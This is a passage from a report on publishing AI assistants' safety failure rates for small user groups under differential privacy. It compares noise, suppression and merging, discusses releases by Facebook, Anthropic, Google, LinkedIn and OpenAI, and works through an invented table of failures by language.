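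Gaussian noise with ρ accounting grows more slowly as the number of tables increases, but under the usual conversion formula it brings no benefit with only ten. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that formula converts ε = 1 to a ρ of about 0.021, and splitting that across ten tables gives each count a variance of about 240. This is more noise than necessary, because an exact condition for Gaussian noise, which Shoham and Ligett also use, allows a variance of 139.

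This table shows how many failures a group needs before sampling error overtakes the noise.

| Overlapping breakdowns sharing ε = 1 | Laplace noise, simple addition | Gaussian noise, ρ formula | Gaussian noise, exact condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 14 |
| 3 | 18 | 72 | 42 |
| 10 | 200 | 240 | 139 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 2,400 | 1,390 |

Laplace noise is the better choice for a handful of breakdowns and Gaussian noise for dozens, but with either one, publishing ten breakdowns considerably reduces accuracy. The evaluator could divide the budget unequally. Giving half of it to the disability table would lower the threshold there to eight failures, but the other nine tables would then need about 650 each under simple addition.

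Combining all the characteristics in one table avoids the overlap, but the cells soon become tiny. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. In a group of six, noise at ε = 1 would typically shift a failure rate by 24 percentage points. Evaluators usually leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category, even when they publish exact figures.

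### More conversations or more people

The threshold also rises when users contribute more than one conversation. If each user can contribute up to k conversations, the noise variance becomes 2k²/ε². With k = 10 and ε = 1, noise is the larger source of error when there are fewer than 200 failures.

An evaluator might hope to make up for this by collecting more conversations from the same people. The table below assumes a 2% failure rate and ε = 1 and gives each error as a share of the expected count.

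| Design | Expected failures | Sampling error | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 users, one conversation each | 8 | 35% | 18% |
| 400 users, ten conversations each | 80 | 11% | 18% |
| 4,000 users, one conversation each | 80 | 11% | 1.8% |

Collecting ten times as many conversations from each user produces ten times as many failures, but the evaluator must also add ten times as much noise to hide any one user, so the relative noise stays the same. Recruiting ten times as many people reduces both the relative noise and the sampling error. The second row also understates sampling error, because it treats a user's ten conversations as independent. Someone who often asks about the same illness may get the same bad advice every time.

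### Group sizes

We have assumed so far that the group's size is public. In that case, noise at ε = 1 shifts the failure rate for the 40 deafblind volunteers, seven of whom received a harmful response, by about 3.5 percentage points.

If the number of deafblind volunteers is also private, and the evaluator splits the budget equally between the count of failures and the count of conversations, the typical error rises to about 7 points. Most of the increase comes from giving the failure count only half the budget, and very little comes from uncertainty about the group's size.

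Publishing the numbers of failures and successes uses less of the privacy budget. Each volunteer is in only one of the two counts, so both can use the full ε = 1 when neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a person. Readers can add the counts to estimate the group's size. The failure rate then has a typical error of about 3 points, no worse than when the size was public.

Shoham and Ligett (2025), in *Differentially private ratio statistics*, point out that the ratio of two noisy numbers has no mathematical average, because the noisy denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. They treat any denominator below 1 as 1, and found that the remaining bias was usually a few per cent of the true ratio. In their simulations, with counts between 50 and 100 and a budget of ε = 1 split between two counts, confidence intervals were about 20% wider than without noise.

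### Zeros and false alarms

For the most severe hazards, readers may care about the difference between no failures and one, which noise is designed to blur. At ε = 1, someone guessing from a noisy count whether the true number was zero or one would be wrong about 30% of the time.

Even an exact count of zero doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If none of 40 users has a harmful conversation, the evaluator can rule out a failure rate above about 7% with 95% confidence. A noisy zero published at ε = 1 is nearly as informative, ruling out rates above about 9%, but one published at ε = 0.1 rules out only rates above 59%. A developer that described this last result as "no failures found" would badly mislead its users.

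Noise can also make a safe system look dangerous, especially in a large table. Suppose an evaluator publishes a table of 280 cells, covering 20 groups and 14 hazard categories. The assistant is equally safe in all of them, with one expected failure per cell. By chance alone, about five cells would show four or more failures. Noise at ε = 1 raises that number to about 13.

The evaluator could restore the old number of false alarms by flagging only cells that show five or more, but would then miss more real problems. If one cell had a true failure rate four times as high as the rest, the evaluator would flag it 57% of the time with an exact table and a threshold of four, but 32% of the time with a noisy table and a threshold of five.

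Repeating the test for the flagged groups with new volunteers is a better remedy. Bi and colleagues warn that using the same data to find an unusual group and to measure it overstates the evidence. This is true of exact tables as well. New volunteers avoid this problem because their results are independent of the first test. The first test also used none of their privacy budget.

### Audits with noisy data

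*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) tested how well auditors can judge fairness from noisy data by simulating audits of two programs. One predicted whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The auditor saw only noisy counts of right and wrong predictions for two racial groups and had to decide whether the program treated them differently. The auditor needed an ε of about 0.5 to reach reliable conclusions with 1,000 records, while an ε of 0.05 was enough with more than 5,000.

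Small samples were a problem even without noise. In a version of the parole data with a large racial gap, 52% of the noisy estimates from 1,000 records at ε = 1 fell within the range that the full data gave, compared with 50% of exact estimates from about 1,550 records. When the real gap was small, a quarter of the exact estimates from 500 records pointed to the wrong group.

These results are encouraging for the method, but the values of ε won't carry over to rare failures. The parole program predicted that most people would reoffend, so 1,000 records included hundreds of positive predictions. A safety test with a 2% failure rate would find about 20 failures in 1,000 conversations. Zaccour and colleagues warn against a very small ε when an audit covers combinations of characteristics. They also tried giving the auditor synthetic records instead of noisy counts, but this worked much worse.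 One generator made the groups look equal no matter how large the true gap was.

Another study, *P2NIA* (2025), proposes a method for private fairness audits and reports precise estimates from modest samples. However, its tests used ε = 10, so they provide little evidence about audits with strong privacy.

The effect also depends on where the noise is added. LinkedIn adds it to individual answers instead of totals, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). About 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Before a fairness test, the system keeps each answer with a probability of about 95% and otherwise replaces it with one of the five other categories at random, which gives ε = 4.5. This protects people before anyone combines their data, but in a category that covers 1% of respondents,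 the people moved in at random would outnumber the real members who remain. Adding noise to the category's total instead, at the same ε, would typically change it by less than one person.

LinkedIn combines the altered answers with estimates from people's surnames and locations, so this calculation doesn't give the error in its final results. Scarce data also limited the tests. In one, LinkedIn merged its six categories into two to get enough pairs of people from different groups to compare.

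LinkedIn's rule for interpreting the results is more worrying, because it rates a system's bias as low if the confidence intervals for all groups overlap. Scarce or noisy data widen the intervals, so a system can pass because the test was weak. A safety evaluator that used this rule would be most likely to clear a system for the groups it knew least about. The evaluator would do better to state the largest gap that its data can't rule out.

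Readers need to know ε to make any of these calculations. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to reduce discrimination in who sees its housing ads, and it now sends noisy counts to an outside reviewer. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, report that Meta hasn't told even the reviewer which ε it uses. If the reviewer ran its own tests and got different numbers, Meta could blame the noise. Under the settlement, the counts also measure how often an ad appears rather than how many people see it, so one person can contribute many times.

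### Full counts and samples

A census tries to count everyone, so noise looks like damage to an exact number, even though the census also misses people. A safety evaluator usually wants to know how often an assistant fails for a whole population, including people who haven't used it yet, but can test only some of them. The evaluator's figures therefore already contain sampling error, and a small amount of noise makes them only a little less certain. *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy* (2021) expresses this difference in a formula in which a full count has zero sampling variance, leaving only the noise.

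Unlike the Census Bureau, the evaluator can often also enlarge its sample. In *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023) proved, for a hypothetical audit of whether a platform shows job advertisements fairly, that an auditor can reach the same statistical confidence with noise as without it by enlarging the sample by a small constant factor. For the deafblind volunteers, the factor depends heavily on ε. To match the precision of an exact result from 40 people, the evaluator would need about 51 at ε = 1 and about 260 at ε = 0.1.

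Sampling can provide some privacy. If an evaluator reviews a random tenth of its users and nobody knows who is in the sample, each person has a 90% chance of being left out. By the formula in *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy*, the evaluator can add noise as if ε were 2.9 and still give everyone a guarantee of ε = 1. The threshold drops from two failures to about a quarter of a failure.

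This helps an evaluator that can't review every conversation, but it isn't a reason to review fewer. Scaling the result up from a tenth of the users multiplies the remaining noise by ten, and the paper found that sampling rarely improves accuracy overall. The benefit also disappears if people know who took part, as they may in a study with volunteers. For surveys, *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) shows that a common way of estimating local poverty or smoking rates already gives a measurable amount of privacy with no added noise.

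### When a larger sample isn't available

An evaluator can't always find more people to test, since a country may have only a few hundred deafblind people who use a particular assistant. Testing the same 40 people every month doesn't solve the problem, because twelve monthly reports sharing ε = 1 would leave about 0.08 for each, and the threshold for a single report would be 288 failures.

Extra volunteers may also differ from the people the evaluator wants to know about. Pfohl and colleagues show that comparisons between groups can be invalid when the sample is biased, unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about that bias. If an evaluator finds extra deafblind volunteers through a technology club, they may be unusually good at spotting bad answers. The larger sample would have less noise and sampling error, but it could give a lower failure rate than most deafblind users experience.

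Rare real incidents are the hardest case. Suppose a developer learns that three users went to hospital last year after following its assistant's medical advice, and five did so this year. The rise could easily be chance, so noise only adds to an already large uncertainty about whether the assistant has become more dangerous. But if a regulator asks how many people the assistant hurt, the developer's records are a full count, as in a census. At ε = 1, noise could make the published figure for last year anything from zero to six. The developer can't improve that figure by collecting more data, because that would mean waiting for more people to get hurt.

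## What happened when technology companies published protected statistics about users?

Several technology companies have published statistics about their users with privacy protections, and a few have used differential privacy. Noise did little harm to large totals but made many small ones useless. Some of the worst errors had other causes, such as minimum group sizes, missing data and unreliable labels.

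| Release | Subject | Protected unit | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's URLs data set, 2020 | Engagement with web links | One user's action on one link | Gaussian noise, and a minimum of about 100 public shares per link |
| Anthropic's Clio, 2024 | Topics of conversations with Claude | No formal unit | Removal of personal details, and a minimum cluster size |
| OpenAI's mental-health rates, 2025 | Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users | OpenAI named none | OpenAI named none |
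| LinkedIn's fairness tests, 2026 | Ranking quality by race | One member's stated race | Noise in each answer at ε = 4.5, plus encryption |
| Google's image study, 2026 | Uses of Gemini's image tools | One conversation | Noise at a total ε of at most 0.04, and a minimum cluster size of 50 |

### Facebook's data on shared links

In April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to give academics data for research on elections and democracy. A new academic body, Social Science One, handled the applications. The main data set came out in February 2020 and covered about 38 million web links shared on Facebook. It gave the number of users who had viewed, clicked, shared or liked each link, by age, gender, country and month. The US figures were also split by users' estimated political leaning.

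The parties first planned to rely on k-anonymity, which requires at least k people to share each combination of characteristics in the data. They switched to differential privacy after privacy experts objected, according to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020). Messing had worked at Facebook and the company paid the others as advisers, though they kept editorial control. In Social Science One's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, the academics said they had agreed to differential privacy to comply with "Facebook's interpretation of the applicable privacy laws".

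The guarantee covered single actions, such as one user sharing one article. Each action could change only one count, by 1, and Facebook added Gaussian noise to every count. Users who took many actions had less protection. For example, if each action had a privacy loss of ρ = 0.001, then at δ = 0.00001, ε would be about 2.2 for a user with 100 actions but about 31 for a user with 10,000. Facebook set the actual noise so that 99% of users had strong protection for all their actions combined. Kifer and colleagues call this a "principled compromise", because protecting every user's whole history wasn't feasible with the tools available.

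Facebook left the noisy counts unchanged, including the negative ones. As in the census, some results were impossible, such as a link with fewer shares than "shares without clicks". But the errors averaged zero, so researchers could add up many counts without the bias caused by removing negative numbers. Census users had to campaign for almost two years to get similar files.

### What researchers could and couldn't study

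Facebook hoped that researchers would use the data to study "mainstream and non-mainstream online news sources" (Facebook, 2020), but the mainstream sources were much easier to study. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano et al., 2024) tracked how liberals and conservatives in the US engaged with news over four years. It covered only the 1% of websites with the most views, because the noise would have swamped the data on the rest. Those 2,629 sites accounted for over 77% of all views and included some fringe outlets. The researchers found that the ideological gap between the news liberals engaged with and the news conservatives engaged with grew in 2018 and again in 2020. They warn against applying their findings to less popular sources.

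A French study, *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021), also found the noise low enough for reliable estimates of how popular each news source was.

Noise built up when researchers added counts together. With three gender categories, seven age groups and 31 months, a single link had 651 view counts for each country outside the US. The noise in their sum was about 25 times as large as the noise in one count. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* suggests using only the months soon after a link is first posted. Fraxanet and colleagues found that about 70% of engagement with news links came in the first two months. For a link from the start of the period, using only those two months would cut the noise by three-quarters. The Census Bureau had limited this problem by measuring the totals for large areas separately.

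Noise can also distort a statistical relationship. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the number of comments on a link depends on its number of views. Random errors in the view counts make the relationship look weaker than it is. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, adapted older methods for correcting measurement error to this problem. In the simplest case, with noise in the view counts,

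corrected slope = estimated slope × observed variance / (observed variance − noise variance)

If the view counts have a variance of 400 after Facebook adds noise with a variance of 100, the estimated slope is on average only 75% of the true one. The researcher can correct the estimate by multiplying it by 400/300, but only because Facebook disclosed how much noise it had added. In more complicated analyses, uncorrected noise can exaggerate a relationship or reverse its direction. The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost information, so the results have wider margins of error. Evans and King also released free software for the calculations, and Facebook adapted the software for its own research platform.

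Some requests were incompatible with the privacy guarantee. Many researchers asked for basic summaries of each variable, such as deciles. Meta refused to provide them all because each would have used more of the privacy budget. Researchers also couldn't study individual users or measure how often someone returned to the same link.

The noise was harder to justify for public posts, because researchers could look up engagement with many of them in CrowdTangle, another Facebook tool, which added no noise. But CrowdTangle didn't cover ordinary users' private posts or provide the same breakdowns by age and politics.

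### How a minimum size tripled the share of fake news

Facebook included a link only if users had shared it publicly about 100 times, and it added a little noise to the number of shares before applying this rule. Facebook set this minimum to keep out private links, such as family photo albums. In one important statistic, the minimum caused a much larger error than the noise did.

*Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared Facebook's data with browsing records that the research company Nielsen collected from a panel of US computer users. In December 2018, fake news sites received 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in the panel, but 10% in Facebook's data set.

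A few weeks after the study came out, Facebook announced that it had mistakenly left out US users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users in the country. With the corrected data, the share of clicks on fake news fell to 7%, still almost three times the panel's figure (Allen et al., *Addendum to: Research note*, 2022).

| Data for December 2018 | Fake news | Other news | Everything else |
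|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen panel, all links that people clicked on Facebook | 2.5% | 24% | 74% |
| Nielsen panel, only links that appear in Facebook's data set | 7% | 39% | 55% |
| Facebook's data set, after the correction | 7% | 36% | 57% |

The second row shows that applying the minimum to the panel produced almost the same figures as Facebook's, which is strong evidence that the minimum was the cause. People tend to share fake news publicly, so 84% of the fake news links in the panel had reached the minimum, compared with only 23% of links to non-news sites.

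A fixed minimum also underrepresents small populations. A false story is more likely to reach 100 shares in India than in a small country, so Allen and colleagues warn against using the data to compare countries. They would have preferred Facebook to drop the minimum and rely on noise alone, or to publish only the website's name for links with few shares. Noise would have made the figures for those links less precise, but the minimum removed them entirely, in a way that favoured one kind of content.

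### Summaries of conversations with AI systems

Anthropic built Clio to summarise what people use its Claude models for without having staff read their conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, describes Clio's protections. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as the user's request, and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions into clusters and summarises each one. It drops clusters with too few conversations (for example, fewer than 50) or too few users. Finally, another model rates each summary for personal information on a five-point scale.

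Anthropic's Clio adds no noise and has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could appear in the system's output if several safeguards fail together, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community. Anthropic considers both problems unlikely and audits the system regularly.

Someone with enough accounts can get around a minimum cluster size. If they write 49 conversations about an unusual illness in a particular town and Clio then publishes a cluster on that subject, at least one other person has probably discussed it. The minimum also hides rare failures. If 49 deafblind users received dangerous medical advice and their conversations formed their own cluster, Clio would drop that cluster.

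Google researchers developed a version with formal privacy guarantees, described in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It groups conversations into clusters with a differentially private method, then adds noise to each keyword's count in a cluster. A language model summarizes each cluster from its most frequent keywords, without seeing the conversations. A name that appears in only one conversation is therefore very unlikely to reach the summary, even if the model that chose the keywords failed to remove it.

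Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a system modelled on Clio and found that Urania resisted a simple privacy attack better while still producing useful summaries. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on Urania, report in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries. But people may prefer a summary because it is more general, and general summaries are poor at revealing rare problems.

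Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. Nobody looked at the prompts or images. The researchers divided the conversations into about 800 clusters and recorded how often each of 21 features appeared, such as a request to change the lighting. In the clusters about viral trends, for example, nearly 80% of conversations involved pictures of people.

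The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation, far stricter than in most real deployments. Someone with 25 conversations in the data would have a total privacy loss of at most ε = 1. Google could use such a small ε because it was studying millions of conversations, mostly in large groups, but it still dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations.

The loss of accuracy showed in the finer comparisons. The researchers also measured the length and complexity of people's prompts, but say the noise made precise comparisons between categories impossible. They ranked countries too, leaving out any with 100 or fewer conversations that had the relevant feature. Somalia came first for requests about lighting, with 28.4%, followed by Malaysia with 28.3%. For a country close to the minimum, sampling error alone would be about 2.4 percentage points, so a lead of 0.1 points would be too small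 to show a real difference. The rankings do not include margins of error.

The study also wasn't designed to find harm. Tucker-Ray and colleagues removed conversations that didn't fit their categories and kept recreational ones only if they matched known social media trends. This filtering could easily have removed unusual misuse.

Methods of this kind usually publish separate noisy counts for each characteristic, according to *SHIP* (2026), which compares Urania with newer methods. This also limits their use for subgroup results. A developer could count conversations by language and, separately, by hazard, but would need counts for combinations of the two to find out whether Somali speakers receive more dangerous medical advice.

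### Differences by race

LinkedIn has come closer to publishing protected results for separate groups. It tests whether its ranking systems treat racial groups differently, using a method it introduced in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024). The method adds noise to members' stated race and splits the data between two teams, one holding estimates of race and the other holding the ranking results. The teams encrypt their data before combining it, and decrypt only the averages for each group.

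The encryption barely reduces accuracy. In a test on artificial data, Osoba and colleagues got results within 0.0003 of the correct values. But testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by one team. The company chose this design partly to avoid keeping a permanent list of members' races, even one with deliberate errors.

In June 2026, Osoba and colleagues reported results for two systems and found no statistically significant racial bias in either. The first system ranks members, and its test compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else. The second recommends items to members, and its test kept all six racial categories. But in the second test, ranking quality for every group was below 80% of the figure for the system's full test data. The researchers think this is because they had to leave out members abroad and in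 certain US states, where the estimates don't work or local law forbids them. So the people in the test probably weren't typical of the system's users, and that is a bigger concern than the noise.

Meta measures racial differences in who sees its ads. It adds noise to group totals instead of to individual answers, which distorts results for small groups less. Airbnb measures racial differences in how often hosts accept bookings, and uses minimum group sizes instead of differential privacy.

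### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis and announced changes to the model.

| Sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
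| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) gets its headline figure by applying the suicide percentage to that total. By the same calculation, about 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

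OpenAI described the figures as initial estimates that might change materially. It explained that its system has to flag some conversations wrongly to catch enough real cases, but it gave no margins of error and no estimate of how many flags were wrong. These omissions matter a great deal because such conversations are so rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users really discuss suicidal plans. A system that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would flag 150 people. The published rate would be 0.15%, compared with a true rate of 0.10%, and almost half of the people flagged would be false alarms.

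The rates also measure how many users were in distress, not how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI said that an update had reduced undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use, but it didn't give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so readers can't work out how many people received a bad response.

OpenAI did give full rates for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new model responded as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. The difference is too large to be chance, but OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

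None of these figures were broken down by age, country, language or disability, so readers couldn't tell whether teenagers were more likely to be in crisis or whether the model responded worse in some languages.

Differential privacy would have allowed many such breakdowns with little loss of accuracy. In a country with 100,000 weekly users, a rate of 0.15% means 150 people. If OpenAI published that count once at ε = 1, the noise would typically change it by one or two. The false alarms and missed cases in the example above would together change it by 50. If OpenAI instead published the count every week for a year, and the same ε = 1 had to cover all 52 reports, the noise would rise to about 27 people per report at δ = 0.00001, which is 18% of the count and twice the sampling error.

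As of 5 December 2026, none of the releases discussed above gives safety failure rates for separate groups of users under differential privacy. LinkedIn reports results by group, but they measure ranking quality. Google has used a strict privacy budget, but to describe ordinary uses of its product. OpenAI has published rates for rare and serious risks, but only for all its users combined.

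## How could results for rare groups be published so that readers can use them?

An invented example can show what readers would gain and lose under different ways of publishing results for rare groups. Suppose a developer tests its assistant in one conversation with each of 22,220 volunteers and sorts the failures by the volunteer's language and hazard category. The group sizes are public because the developer recruited a fixed number of speakers of each language.

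| Language | Users | Self-harm | Dangerous medical advice | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 120 |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 12 | 44 | 10 |
| Somali | 200 | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| Tigrinya | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The assistant gives dangerous medical advice to 1% of English speakers, 8% of Somali speakers and 20% of Tigrinya speakers.

### Four ways to publish one table

The developer could publish these exact counts, or it could withhold every count below 5, which would leave five blanks in the bottom two rows. It could also merge groups until no count is below 5. Merging Somali and Tigrinya speakers would still give only two self-harm failures and one fraud failure, so the developer would have to add the Spanish speakers and call the combined group "other languages".

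The fourth option is to add whole-number Laplace noise to each count. A total ε of 1 covers all twelve counts because the cells don't overlap. The result might look like this, and each noisy count will be within 3 of the true count at least 95% of the time.

| Language | Users | Self-harm | Dangerous medical advice | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20,000 | 101 | 200 | 119 |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 12 | 46 | 10 |
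| Somali | 200 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Tigrinya | 20 | −1 | 5 | 0 |

A reader who wants to know how the assistant treats Tigrinya speakers in general also has to allow for sampling error. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals for the rate of dangerous medical advice. The last row allows for both sampling error and noise.

| Method | English | Spanish | Somali | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | 0.9% to 1.1% | 1.6% to 2.9% | 5% to 13% | 6% to 44% |
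| Suppression | 0.9% to 1.1% | 1.6% to 2.9% | 5% to 13% | 0% to 44% |
| Merged groups | 0.9% to 1.1% | 2.2% to 3.7% for all three | (merged) | (merged) |
| Noise | 0.9% to 1.1% | 1.7% to 3.1% | 4% to 12% | 5% to 53% |

Noise widens the Tigrinya interval, but it was already very wide. Even so, the exact count is much stronger evidence of a problem than the noisy one. If the true rate for Tigrinya speakers were 1%, an exact count of four or more would occur about once in 23,000 tests, and a noisy count of five or more would occur about once in 140.

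| Question | Exact counts | Suppression | Merged groups | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Tigrinya speakers get dangerous medical advice more often than English speakers? | Yes | Can't tell | Can't tell | Very probably |
| Is medical advice the most common failure for Somali speakers? | Yes | Yes | Can't tell | Yes |
| Did any Tigrinya speaker in the test get a harmful response about self-harm? | No | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
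| How many Somali and Tigrinya speakers in the test got dangerous medical advice? | 20 | 16 to 20 | Can't tell | About 16 to 24 |
| Could someone who knows the results of the other 19 Tigrinya speakers work out the twentieth's? | Yes | Sometimes | Only by knowing every other result in the merged group | No, though a 50% guess could become 73% |

Merging makes the results least useful here. The 2.9% rate for "other languages" is accurate but mainly describes the Spanish speakers. Suppression keeps the Somali result, but only while the developer publishes no totals by hazard. If it published those totals, it would have to hide more cells so that readers couldn't work out the suppressed ones by subtraction.

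Of the three protective methods, adding noise lets readers answer the most questions, because this developer uses its whole privacy-loss budget on one table. If the same ε = 1 had to cover ten overlapping tables, each count could be off by about 30, and the figure for 20 Tigrinya speakers would be useless. The developer would then do better to merge the groups before adding noise. A merged count of 64 with a margin of 30 would still suggest that speakers of other languages fare worse than English speakers.

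### Letting a noisy count choose the detail

A publisher doesn't have to give every group the same table. In September 2023 the Census Bureau published counts for about 1,500 detailed ethnic groups and tribes in its Detailed Demographic and Housing Characteristics File A. Larger groups got more detail on age. Haney, Berghel and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTab-P*, describe the program that decided how much. For most groups in each area, it works as follows:

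1. It counts the group's members and adds noise, using 10% of the budget for that group. The Bureau never publishes this count.
2. It compares the noisy count with a set of thresholds to choose between a total and a table by sex and age.
3. It counts the members again at the chosen level of detail and adds fresh noise, using the other 90%.
4. If it has chosen a table, it adds up the noisy cells to get the total.

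The first count needs noise because the choice of table also reveals information about the group's size. If the choice depended on an exact count, one extra person could change what is published from a single total to a full table, and anyone could infer that the group had just reached the threshold.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods for the Detailed Demographic and Housing Characteristics File A* (2023) gives an example with a hypothetical 5,350 Singaporeans in the United States. The program adds noise of 5 to get 5,355, which qualifies the group for nine age categories for each sex. It then adds separate noise to each of the 18 cells, and the published total is 5,372.

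| What a detailed group receives | Nation and states | Counties, towns, tracts and tribal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (no minimum) | Under 22 |
| Total only | 0 to 499 | 22 to 999 |
| Sex by 4 age categories | 500 to 999 | 1,000 to 4,999 |
| Sex by 9 age categories | 1,000 to 6,999 | 5,000 to 19,999 |
| Sex by 23 age categories | 7,000 or more | 20,000 or more |
| 95% margin of error for each noisy count | ±3 | ±11 |

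Broader "regional" groups, such as Caribbean or Polynesian, have a margin of ±50 everywhere and need at least 94 people to appear below state level. The margins cover only the noise, not people the census missed. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Data Quality for Detailed Race and Ethnicity Groups* (2023), fewer than 5% of counts fell outside these margins. The average error in a single age and sex cell was 1.2 people for states and 4.4 for counties.

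The margins would have been smaller if each person had belonged to only one group. A person could report up to eight races and one ethnicity, and so could appear in nine groups at each level. For a single count, the margin is

95% margin = 1.96 × √(9 / (2 × 0.9ρ))

For counties ρ was 0.159, which gives a margin of 11. Haney and colleagues calculate that counting at most three races per person would have cut the margins by a third. But it would have left people out of some groups they had named, and the Bureau's policy committee decided against it. An evaluator whose users can belong to several language or disability groups has the same choice between smaller margins and counting each user in every group they name.

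Extra detail also makes the totals less accurate. A county group that receives only a total has a margin of ±11, but one with four age categories for each sex has eight noisy cells, and its total has a margin of ±31. A group that grows from 999 to 1,000 people will therefore usually get a less accurate total. The Bureau could have avoided this by measuring the total separately, but the cells would then have been noisier.

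The minimum of 22 is meant to keep the program from reporting communities that don't exist. Without it, a margin of ±11 would often make a group with no members in a county appear to have a few. But the minimum also biases the published counts upward. By the same formula, a county group with 15 members would appear about one time in eight, only when noise raised its count by at least 7, so its average published count would be about 24.

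The cut-off doesn't remove every invented community either. An empty group has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, but there are many empty groups. The Bureau withheld 98.5% of the detailed totals for census tracts, nearly all of them for groups with no members there. As a result, up to about 0.7% of the tract totals it did publish could describe groups with nobody in the tract. A safety table with thousands of empty cells would have the same problem.

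The civil-rights group Advancing Justice – AAJC (2024) called the lower thresholds an improvement on 2010 and recognised the value of fixing margins in advance. It also warned that the method has limits and that usable data matter as much as accurate data. One limit is that sums become less reliable as users add more counts, because the program doesn't make county counts add up to the state count.

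An AI evaluator could use adaptive detail when it has many hazard categories. Suppose the developer in the example had 14 categories instead of three. Adding up 14 noisy cells to get the total for Tigrinya speakers, a group of 20, would give a margin of about ±10, compared with ±3 for a single noisy count of all their failures. Publishing one total for the smallest groups and a full breakdown for the largest would be more useful to readers than publishing 14 nearly meaningless numbers for a small group. The developer could choose the level of detail from the public group sizes without weakening privacy, so it wouldn't need a noisy first count.

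### Borrowing strength from other groups

A more ambitious option is pooling, which means estimating a small group's failure rate partly from the results of similar groups. If the assistant does badly with older users and with Somali speakers, it probably does badly with older Somali speakers too, even if the test included only six of them.

Herlihy and colleagues developed a version called structured regression. It starts with an average rate, then adds an adjustment for each characteristic (such as age or race), one for each exact combination of characteristics, and others for relevant facts such as medical history. It chooses the adjustments that minimise

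Σ (estimated rate − observed rate)² / variance + λ × (sum of the adjustments' sizes)

Dividing by the variance gives less weight to small groups, whose observed rates are less reliable. The second term penalises large adjustments. When λ is zero, every group gets its observed rate, and when λ is very large, all groups get the same average. A value in between is chosen by testing how well the estimates predict held-out data.

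To test structured regression, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions of diabetes patients as the whole population, so they knew the true values. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 and estimated how well a program that predicts readmission worked for 32 combinations of race, age and gender. Structured regression was much more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A competing method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

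These results are good, but they don't come from the kind of data a safety table would contain. The other test used speech-recognition errors, and Herlihy and colleagues say the method needs more validation for other applications. The method also assumes that each group's observed rate is right on average, which is false if the Tigrinya speakers who volunteered are unusual. For one measure, the intervals stayed so wide that the researchers called the result inconclusive rather than evidence of equal performance.

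The greatest danger is that pooling can hide a group that really is different. In the speech data, the programs made the most errors on Black men and the fewest on white women, and structured regression moved both groups' rates towards the average. A simpler method called empirical Bayes, which was about as accurate in the diabetes test, shows why:

pooled rate = average + V / (V + S) × (observed rate − average)

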